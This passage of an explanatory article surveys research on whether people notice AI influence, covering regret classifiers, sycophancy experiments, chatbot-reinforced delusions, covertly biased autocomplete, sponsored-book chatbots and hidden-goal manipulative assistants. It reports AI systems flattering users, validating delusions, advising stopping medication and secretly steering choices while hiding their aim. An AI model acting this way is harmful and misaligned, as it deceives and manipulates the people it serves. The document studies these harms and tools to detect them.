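The way the researchers found realised distortions of action and value judgment made low ratings almost inevitable, although Anthropic describes those ratings as a reversal of the usual pattern. The researchers told the classifier to count an action as distorted only if the user had acted under Claude's influence and then expressed regret, resentment or a recognition that the action did not reflect their own judgment. A user who had just written "you made me do stupid things" was unlikely to press thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues give the same explanation. The ratings confirm that people who complained in words were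 also dissatisfied, but they don't cover people who sent an equally uncharacteristic message and were happy with it.

The high ratings for false beliefs also result partly from how the classifier identified them. It could count a belief as distorted if the user declared themselves newly convinced, for example by thanking Claude for opening their eyes, and people who say that are likely to rate the conversation well. But it could also count users who said they felt foolish for having believed something false. Most of the users in the summary expressed continued belief even though regret would also have qualified, so their lack of regret is better evidence than the regret of the people who sent messages. Still, someone who realizes a belief is false may leave the conversation without saying so.

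### How much regret the researchers could have missed

The realised rates can't show that distorted beliefs are more common than distorted actions, because the classifier looked for different signs in each case. It found signs of a false belief in about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for one, and signs of a distorted action in about one in 50. A confident statement was enough to count as a false belief, while a distorted action had to come with regret or something close to it. Value judgments had the strictest test in practice, since the user had to adopt a value from Claude and later disown it because of Claude's influence. A user who adopted a value and kept it would not have been counted, so finding no cases is weak evidence that there were none.

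The same requirement prevents anyone from calculating how often people regret a distorted action. Leaving aside classifier errors,

cases found = distorted actions × P(regret) × P(user says so in the same conversation)

Only the number of cases found, about 270, is known. If 30% of people who regret an action say so in the same conversation, 270 cases would imply 900 regretted actions. If 90% of distorted actions led to regret, there would be 1,000 distorted actions, of which 100 went unregretted. If only 30% led to regret, there would be 3,000, of which 2,100 went unregretted. The researchers would have found the same number of cases either way, although 21 times as many people would have noticed nothing wrong in the second situation.

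The method is also more likely to catch quick regret, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and could not follow a user from one to the next. A user who texts a former partner may get an answer within the hour, while the conversation is still open. Someone who resigns on Claude's advice might take months to regret it, and the researchers would see that regret only if the user returned to the old conversation and said so. This may be partly why the regret in the summaries looks so immediate.

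Sharma and colleagues say their figures are probably a lower bound, since people can act against their values without noticing, or notice and never tell the chatbot. That seems likely, but false alarms could also have inflated the figures. The researchers tested the classifiers for realised distortion on only a handful of genuine examples. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 13,000 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted action, about 130 of the 270 cases would be mistakes. The researchers argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious errors when they scanned for examples.

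Some of the 270 cases may also not involve anything the user did in the outside world. The classifier's instructions let it count regret about using the AI itself, such as "I've become too reliant on you for decisions". That is more like regretting hours spent on a phone than regretting sending a message.

The true number of regretted actions is unknown, but it is a small part of all the actions people take on AI advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter, such as their health, with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and the rate was still 60% for severe personal issues and high-stakes recommendations.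 Following the advice did not improve people's well-being, but people don't necessarily regret following advice that doesn't help.

Researchers could find the missing rate by asking everyone who had acted on an AI's advice whether they regretted it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The researchers asked participants whether they regretted what they had disclosed to the chatbot, but not whether they regretted acting on its advice. In the pilot, the model escalated the emotional content of some conversations, which suggests how an AI adviser could make a quarrel worse. The researchers rewrote the model's instructions before the main trial.

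### Why a sent message is easier to regret than a belief

A person who sends a message written by an AI can judge it by the recipient's reply and by how they would have put it themselves. The woman who asked a chatbot to write her comment about the forest still holds her own position, so she can reread the comment and see that it doesn't match. Someone who makes that comparison might say, "It wasn't me." The exact words are still on the screen, whereas people who want to check whether an opinion has changed have to rely on memory.

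But people don't always make the comparison in time. The users who regretted their messages had generally been content to send them, and in the experiments with swapped photographs, people fluently defended choosing faces they had rejected. The reply is probably what moves a user from "perfect, I'll send this" to "I regretted it instantly." If so, a message that misrepresents its sender but gets a warm answer will cause no regret, at least for a while. Someone who gets a date with charming messages written by an AI may notice the mismatch only when they talk in person.

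Recipients may often respond well to messages written with AI. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the widespread use of AI to write them. But *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports experiments in which readers treated messages, such as an apology to a friend, as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character when a label disclosed that AI had helped to write them. Someone who sends an AI-written apology could therefore be pleased with it or regret it, depending on whether the friend finds out.

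Regret can also arise without any distortion. A rejection hurts no matter who wrote the message, and the sender's own words might have fared no better. The chatbot is easy to blame, whether or not it was responsible, because it is a prominent and plausible cause, and blaming it may hurt less than blaming oneself. Some people may also feel bad about using AI at all. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reviews research on "AI guilt", including a study in which high school students worried that others would judge them for using AI and that they were misrepresenting their skills. A sender who says "it wasn't me" could be expressing the same discomfort about a message that accurately expressed their views. The researchers excluded regret that users did not connect to Claude, but they could not check whether users were right to make that connection.

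People who adopt a false belief also see results when they act on it, but the belief affects how they interpret those results. Someone who confronts relatives about an imagined conspiracy will probably meet angry denials, which they would also expect from conspirators. In the severe cases of this kind, users had built explanations in which all evidence counted as confirmation. Other beliefs are easier to test. Potentially distorted beliefs were most often about what other people think or feel. A user who is sure that a colleague secretly loves them can ask the colleague, but many users asked Claude again instead.

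A user whose value judgment has changed may never get a reply that contradicts the new one. Anthropic gives the example of a chatbot that tells someone in a troubled relationship to put self-protection ahead of communication. If that person leaves and is sad afterwards, the sadness doesn't show that leaving was a mistake, because people are also sad after separations they were right to make. They would also have to judge the decision by their present values, which the chatbot may have changed, much as the students in the busing experiment judged their old opinions by their new ones. Sharma and colleagues compare this to people who gradually lose themselves in a relationship and recognise it only years later.

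## Flattery and false beliefs that leave users satisfied

People seldom regret a conversation in which they were told they were right. Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates its users beyond what the facts support. Such an AI can change how people judge their own quarrels or theories, and people tend to rate it more highly than a franker AI. In the worst documented cases, people talked for months with a chatbot that endorsed a delusion.

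### How often AI models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The prompts were 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

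The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points. People affirmed the user in 39% of the advice cases, and the models apparently scored 48 points higher. The models affirmed 51% of the Reddit writers, whom the forum's readers had all judged to be wrong, and 47% of the harmful acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. These figures count only answers that explicitly took a side. The typical model did so on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so a model that usually stayed neutral could still score high.

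Newer models still tend to agree with users. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini survey questions along with the user's view. The model agreed with the user 71.7% of the time without special instructions and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first.

### What agreement did to people's view of a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the writer of a Reddit post about a quarrel, whom readers had judged to be wrong. They read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either backed them or disapproved. All participants then rated how right they thought they were, and how willing they were to apologise, improve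 the situation or change something about themselves.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply credited to an AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got agreement with people who got disapproval. On the seven-point scale, agreement in the live chat raised participants' feeling of being right by about one point and lowered their willingness to make amends by half a point. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who got disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got agreement.

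The AI that agreed with participants left them less willing to apologise than the other version did. They still rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that chose between the two versions by user satisfaction would therefore have picked the one that agreed with users.

Many participants called the sycophantic AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the paper's 2025 preprint, such descriptions were about equally common for the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions, so people seem to have considered the AI as fair when it agreed with them as when it criticized them. In the second experiment, agreement had a larger effect on people who rated the adviser as more objective. But they gave that rating after reading its verdict, and may have considered it objective because they had accepted the verdict.

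In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply swayed them just as much.

Participants answered the questions right after the exchange, and the article describes no later follow-up. Some of them may have cooled off and apologised the next day.

### Agreement compared with neutral advice

These experiments had no neutral AI, because participants often read neutral answers as approval. The gaps in the table therefore combine the effects of agreement and disapproval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so the disapproving chatbot may have persuaded some people to apologize when they were not at fault.

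In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a neutral version of the sycophantic AI by using a second AI pass to remove validating language. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version did. The questions differed from those Cheng and colleagues asked, so the result doesn't contradict theirs, but it suggests that disapproval accounted for part of the effect they found.

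A longer trial by the same researchers found a different downside, lower satisfaction with real-life social contact. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none, and those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it than the other AI users did by theirs, and this feeling grew even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent as much time with other people.

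The researchers had labelled social satisfaction an exploratory measure, and the difference is small. If it is real, users would struggle to trace it to the AI. When someone comes home slightly disappointed from dinner with a friend, the friend is a far more obvious cause than last night's chatbot conversation. The dissatisfaction was statistically associated with how close the AI came to matching other people at making participants feel understood. On that measure, other people scored 0.56 points higher than the AI in the neutral group and 0.13 points higher in the sycophantic group.

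Users may still choose such an AI knowingly. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to call its advice objective. When people have several chatbots to compare, many can apparently distinguish one that is pleasant to talk to from one that gives good advice.

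### Firmer opinions

Naveed and Fain report that Rathje and colleagues found people's attitudes more extreme and more certain after political conversations with a sycophantic AI. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) adds that the participants also became more inclined to rate themselves as better than average. The three-week trial did not reproduce this change in self-ratings when comparing the sycophantic AI with the neutral one.

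A person who becomes more certain may have even less to notice than one who changes sides. The students in the busing experiment had switched positions, and their first questionnaires would have shown them the change. But someone who already favoured a policy and favours it more strongly after a chat gives the same answer as before when asked which side they are on.

Naveed and Fain's own experiment gives a weaker result. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version people talked to did not reliably affect how often they changed their opinions, but those who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

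The ratings in that experiment differed more clearly. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. In a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, this version stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Yet participants rated the ordinary and most sycophantic versions about the same. They had little chance to see this difference in accuracy because they were discussing opinions, where a chatbot seldom has to abandon a correct fact.

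AI advice can be sycophantic and still have a benefit. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that AI advice made people's choices more accurate on average and more similar to each other, though the choices converged less when the advice was more sycophantic.

### Noticing flattery and noticing what it does

Many users recognise flattery, and some dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how ChatGPT users detect it. Some watch for openings such as "Absolutely phenomenal question". Others ask about something they already know, such as the quality of their own writing, or compare ChatGPT's answer with another model's.

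People who know that chatbots can be sycophantic may still miss it in a particular chat. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on machine-learning problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. Half noticed no difference between the two, although twelve participants had described chatbots in everyday life contradicting themselves to keep agreeing with the user. Some who noticed a difference attributed it to the task or to how they had worded their requests. But participants felt that they improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, so the preference for agreement may not extend to work where people need a correct solution.

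*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning people about sycophancy protects them from it. In the study, 2,610 participants talked with a sycophantic AI about a real conflict, and some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warning lowered their trust in the AI's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their rating of its objectivity by 0.11. However, they felt just as understood and cared for as participants who saw no warning, and were not reliably more willing to repair the conflict. They felt only 0.08 standard deviations less in the right, with a confidence interval from 0.19 less to 0.03 more.

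The paper's title overstates the contrast a little, because the changes in perception were small too, and the interval doesn't rule out a drop of 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. But the warning can't have undone much of the flattery's effect. The figures from Cheng and colleagues' live chats imply that agreement and disapproval left people about 0.63 standard deviations apart, so even a drop of 0.19 would remove less than a third of that gap.

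Flattery may continue to work after people notice it because they don't discount it enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives their new theory a 10% chance of being right. They believe that the chatbot praises 80% of good theories and 20% of bad ones, so each compliment multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 20 = 4:

odds after n compliments = (10 ÷ 90) × 4^n

Three compliments raise the person's estimate of the probability that the theory is good to 88%, but if the chatbot praises every theory, those compliments carry no information. If the person notices the flattery and assumes that the chatbot praises 90% of good theories and 60% of bad ones, each compliment multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Ten compliments still raise the probability to 86%, so noticing the flattery delays the false belief but doesn't prevent it.

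A careful person would not treat ten compliments on the same theory as ten separate pieces of evidence, but in a long chat the chatbot can praise new details each time. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that even a user who weighs evidence perfectly rationally can end up convinced of something false.

### Delusions that grew in long chats

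The same paper counts almost 300 documented cases of people who developed delusional beliefs in long chatbot conversations. Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and came to believe he was living in a simulation. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which collects cases from press and clinical reports, records that the chatbot advised him to stop his prescribed medication, take more ketamine and cut his social ties.

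*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them, by their own or their families' account. A language model labelled the 391,562 messages and flagged signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. That figure includes summaries of what the user had just said, which can be harmless. More worryingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the users or their ideas. When one user who believed they had invented a way to see into the future decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them for it.

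Many of these users were delighted with the conversations. One thanked the chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for".

The logs are not proof that the chatbots caused the delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes the rival explanation, that the beliefs would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot said, and notes that contradicting a delusion often fails. Some patients also had other risk factors. One woman in *Lost in Delusion* had been short of sleep for 36 hours and was taking stimulants again. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose episode began with drug use, though the chatbot then appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice.

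*DelusionEval* (2026) replays parts of real logs to different models and finds that larger and more recent ones show some of these behaviours less often, though the rates remain high. It tests only the models' replies, so it can't show whether a better reply would have changed a user's mind.

### How people left these beliefs

Researchers do not appear to have counted what most often ends such a belief, but the available accounts suggest that discomfort is rarely enough. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who had come out of a delusional spiral. Several of them had lost sleep or money or strained their relationships during it. These were strong aftereffects, but a person who believes they are completing a great discovery can regard them as sacrifices the work requires.

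The published summaries of the 19 logs don't describe any belief that ended because a prediction failed, even though a failed prediction ought to be harder to excuse. Some of the people interviewed had publicised their theories, contacted outsiders or pursued patents, any of which could have brought a blunt rejection. The chatbots sometimes explained away contrary evidence. When one user brought articles and the opinions of people they knew, the chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something suppressed.

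At least one user gave up such a belief after consulting a second AI. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks in 2025 developing what he took for a mathematical breakthrough with ChatGPT, and repeatedly asked it whether the idea was real. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in *The New York Times* that August that he stopped believing after he described the work to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false. Gemini had not been part of the weeks of conversation that produced the theory, whereas the user with the articles had taken the contrary evidence back to the same chatbot.

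In the clinical reports, someone other than the user usually raised the alarm. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. When they confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers and told her, falsely, that a love interest returned her feelings. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already taking medication for psychosis. His parents noticed that he was becoming secretive while he was spending most evenings alone with an AI.

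These relatives got someone into treatment or noticed that the treatment was failing, which is different from talking a person out of a belief. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, a poster by Yang and colleagues, lists rejecting family members' concerns as a common experience. Doctors mainly see patients whom somebody else has brought in, so their reports probably exaggerate the role of other people. Those reports would not include anyone who stopped believing a theory on their own, for example after a good night's sleep.

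*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the largest collection of accounts. Of its 185 reports to a support group, 95 came from users and 90 from relatives, friends and others. Raters found a loss of insight, meaning that the person could not recognise their beliefs as symptoms, in 22.1% of users' own accounts and 60.0% of the accounts from other people. People who still held their delusions had little reason to report harm, and the cases that others reported may also have been more severe. Only eight reports mentioned a recovery, and the survey did not ask what had led to it.

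Even people who no longer believe a delusion don't always blame the chatbot. One of Yang and colleagues' interviewees accused it of "planting seeds of grandiosity", but others described the episode as "Stupid" or "I was just wrong". Another refused to give up chatbots because they were useful for work. One user in the 19 logs forgave the chatbot, telling it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

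## Covert steering of opinions and purchases

Researchers have had AI systems steer people towards ordinary opinions about school tests and towards ordinary novels, and most of those people reported nothing wrong. Such opinions and novels don't look strange to anyone, unlike a delusion that grows in a long chat, which usually looks strange to somebody, even if not to the person who holds it.

### Opinions that moved during an essay

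Williams-Ceci and colleagues designed a biased writing assistant to work like a normal word processor, and it shifted people's attitudes. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. While some of them typed, the language model GPT-3.5 suggested continuations of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. A control group wrote without suggestions, and another group did the same after reading a fixed list of the AI's arguments. The closing survey mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones so that participants would not guess the purpose.

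People who had seen the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group did, on a scale where 1 meant "no", 3 "not sure" and 5 "yes". An average shift of that size could come from half of them moving one step. The suggestions moved people more than the list of arguments did, so new information can't explain the whole effect. About 30% of the writers accepted no suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. People who refuse a suggestion presumably tend to disagree with it, so one would expect this group to end up further from the AI's position than the control group.

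In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions, then weeks later assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the tool continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People's opinions again moved towards the AI's, while the control group's did not change.

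Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Some may have meant mainly that the arguments were reasonable, which one-sided arguments can be. But most participants also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments, although on average it had.

An earlier study by one of the same researchers found a similar pattern. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and were also more likely to say they held that opinion. The 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects, so the new opinions may have faded within days, or daily use of such a tool may strengthen them.

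### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American ebook readers each choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive the book they chose. The software secretly picked a random fifth of the books shown to each person to treat as sponsored. Some people used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five recent AI models, which recommended five books at a time.

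The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. Afterwards, they asked participants who had used it, "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" People who had used search got a matching question. Participants could also trade their book for a dollar.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Kept the book over $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
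| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% |

The software picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no better than the others on average, and people choosing freely would have taken one about 20% of the time. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuading chatbot changed the choices of at least 34 in 100 people, but raised the number who said they noticed bias by only 12 in 100. When the chatbot hid its aim, it changed at least 14 choices in 100, and the number who said they noticed bias rose by 4 in 100, a rise that could be due to chance.

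The chatbots did much of their steering through their descriptions of the books they were not promoting. They nearly always praised the sponsored book in superlatives and wrote 67 more words about it than about each of the others, but they also attached caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence. Caveats and flat descriptions predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did, although the experiment did not control when the chatbots used them, so the link may not be causal. Shoppers know to discount lavish praise, but a dull description of an unfamiliar novel arouses no suspicion because only someone who knew the novel could tell that it deserved better.

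The steered readers were also content with their choices. People with the persuading chatbot rated their confidence that the book suited them at an average of 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people with the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups chose the book over one dollar about equally often, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That reading is generous, because most people in every group preferred the dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few can have been deeply attached to their choice, and the readers were judging books they had only just picked.

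The steering may not have harmed anyone in the experiment. The sponsored book was drawn at random from five relevant suggestions, so it may have suited its reader as well as any of the other four and left nothing to regret. But a real sponsor could pay to promote something worse or more expensive, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that buyers would notice the steering in that case.

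### The choice that never happened

What steering does to one person is a difference:

effect of steering = the choice they made − the choice they would have made without it

People know what they chose but not what they would have chosen without the AI's influence, so they have nothing to compare their choice with. Researchers compare groups instead. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, compares people whom an AI covertly steered on policy, finance or health with a control group, across nine studies and 10,101 participants. This gives the average effect on a group, but individual participants still can't tell what they would otherwise have decided.

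Users notice many aftereffects by comparing what happened with what they earlier intended or believed, as when someone who meant to stop scrolling at ten looks at the clock. A reader who opens a shopping assistant with no particular book in mind cannot make that comparison, nor can a writer who has never formed an opinion on fracking. Even people who have made a definite choice may not notice when it is switched, as experiments on choice blindness showed.

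With chatbot advertising, some users do have a reference point. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers at the University of Michigan told 179 people that they were assessing a chatbot's personality. In four of the six groups, the chatbot included products in its answers, such as a particular app in a diet plan. Between 67% and 88% of the people in those groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant, who had used the chatbot to write a story, noticed that it mentioned Marvel but thought "it didn't seem like it was trying to make me like [Marvel]".

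Some participants with more experience of chatbots recognised the advertising immediately. One called it fairly obvious "because most LLMs [large language models] do not do that". This person could compare the answers with those of other chatbots, which would help less if most chatbots carried such ads. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, note that OpenAI is introducing ads in ChatGPT but says it won't let them alter the chatbot's replies.

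Tang and Shin, who carried out the Michigan research, add that many users preferred the answers with ads and found them friendlier and more helpful. The results in the original paper are more mixed. People who got undisclosed ads from the stronger of two models gave the highest ratings for helpfulness and credibility, but participants generally saw chatbots with ads as more biased and less trustworthy. Each group had only about 30 people, so small differences in ratings mean little.

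Users can also create a reference point by writing down their own thoughts before turning to AI, so they can later see which ideas they already had. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes his thoughts down first.

### Noticing bias, intent or an effect

People can notice that an answer is one-sided, that it is intended to persuade them, or that it has changed their mind. Researchers tend to call all three "detection", which makes their figures look more comparable than they are. Salvi and colleagues asked about bias, while Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked whether the suggestions were balanced and whether they had influenced the writer.

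In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 shopping assistant steer people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. When asked, 61% believed the assistant had tried to influence their choice, so "without detection" applies only to the other 39%. The researchers estimate that about 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other product. The effect was smaller among those who noticed the attempt, but it did not disappear. Noticing a sales attempt doesn't tell shoppers how much of their enthusiasm came from the assistant.

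The 61% is much higher than the 22% who noticed bias in the persuading book chatbot. Favouritism may be easier to spot between two products than in a list of five books that changes with every request. Shops try to influence customers, so people may also be more willing to say that a shopping assistant tried to influence them than to call it biased.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted the suspicions that participants voiced without being asked. In this trial, 233 people discussed invented situations with an assistant built on GPT-4o. The situations involved either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each offered one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral assistant tried to help, while a manipulative one had a hidden goal of steering the person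 to a particular harmful option. A third version had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful purchase | Called it helpful | Voiced suspicion unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |

These figures are for purchases. The paper's abstract gives slightly different ones for harmful choices, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the manipulative one, but the gap is large either way. In the emotional situations, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. Only 8.1% of the manipulative assistant's users in these situations voiced suspicion.

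The list of tactics made users more suspicious of the assistant without making it more effective. With about 39 people per group, the difference in suspicion between the two manipulative assistants is roughly six people, so it may not replicate. If it does, an overseer who relied on users' suspicions would rank the two assistants differently even though they did about equal harm.

Asking people whether they noticed bias can make them suspect it. Of the people who used the search page in the book experiment, 11.7% said they had noticed bias, but only 24% of the books they named as favoured were sponsored, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Many had probably noticed nothing until they were asked. By contrast, among people who said they had noticed bias in the persuading chatbot, 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

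Researchers therefore need to compare a "yes" rate with the rate among people who had little or nothing to detect. Werner and colleagues compare people whom the assistant pushed in opposite directions, and that comparison doesn't show how many would have suspected a neutral assistant. Counting unprompted comments avoids this problem but misses everyone who had doubts and didn't mention them.

Researchers try to limit the effect by asking late. The Michigan team did not mention advertising until participants had rated the chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues let participants flag manipulative messages while planning a trip, but left the questionnaires on trust in AI and on misinformation until the end for the same reason. They also asked afterwards how present manipulative tactics had been, from "very absent" to "very present". That answer describes the conversation, so someone could choose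 "very present" and still believe, rightly or wrongly, that the tactics had not affected them.

### Warnings and labels

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some writers beforehand that the tool was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in attitudes, and Naaman said "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

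The researchers had expected warnings to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation. Their experiments were not designed to find the cause of the shift, but Williams-Ceci suggested three explanations to Dolan. People may adjust an opinion to fit what they have just written, they may infer their opinion from what they wrote, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily. In each case, the shift comes from the person's own essay or memory, which a warning about the tool does not remove. Most writers also believed the tool had not influenced them, so they would have seen no reason to correct their opinions.

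Labels did little better in the book experiment. The labelled group learned at the start that the chatbot would promote some products and saw "Sponsored" beside each promoted book, but still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time. The confidence interval for the labels' effect runs from about 15 percentage points fewer sponsored choices to 4 points more, so labels may help somewhat, but they can't have undone most of the persuasion. Only 39.9% of this group said they had noticed bias. Some of the others had probably seen the labels but didn't count open promotion as bias.

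A label also covers only part of what the chatbot did. It identifies the sponsored book but doesn't show that the chatbot undersold the other four. People can also miss the label. In the Michigan study, each answer with an ad had a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right, but about half of the people who got these answers said they hadn't noticed it, and almost nobody clicked on it.

More specific warnings have worked much better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them had a tool that marked manipulative replies as they appeared, highlighted the wording, named the tactic and explained what hidden goal it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the tool.

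The tool shows users when they are under pressure and in which direction, which a general warning may not. In a pilot with 12 people, one participant recalled sensing that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and said the tags made it more apparent. This person already felt the pressure, and the tags helped explain it. The pilot chatbot was often so blatant that participants noticed the manipulation without help, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

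The 78% may overstate the protection, because people who have just seen a tool tag a chatbot as manipulative may not want to admit that the chatbot influenced them. The chatbot had a harmful aim in every conversation, so the experiment can't show whether such tags would also put people off good advice. The researchers also chose the hidden objective themselves, whereas a tool monitoring a commercial chatbot would have to infer it from the conversation.

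### Signals that could come later

People can still be disappointed by a purchase they were steered into, and Sabour and colleagues designed their harmful options with this in mind. One was a product modelled on online scams, available only for pre-order from the supplier's website and with few or no reviews. Another was cheap to buy but needed a subscription whose fees would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. A real buyer would notice when nothing arrived or the charges mounted up, but would probably blame the seller before suspecting the assistant that recommended the product. The purchases in the study were hypothetical, so no participant experienced these problems.

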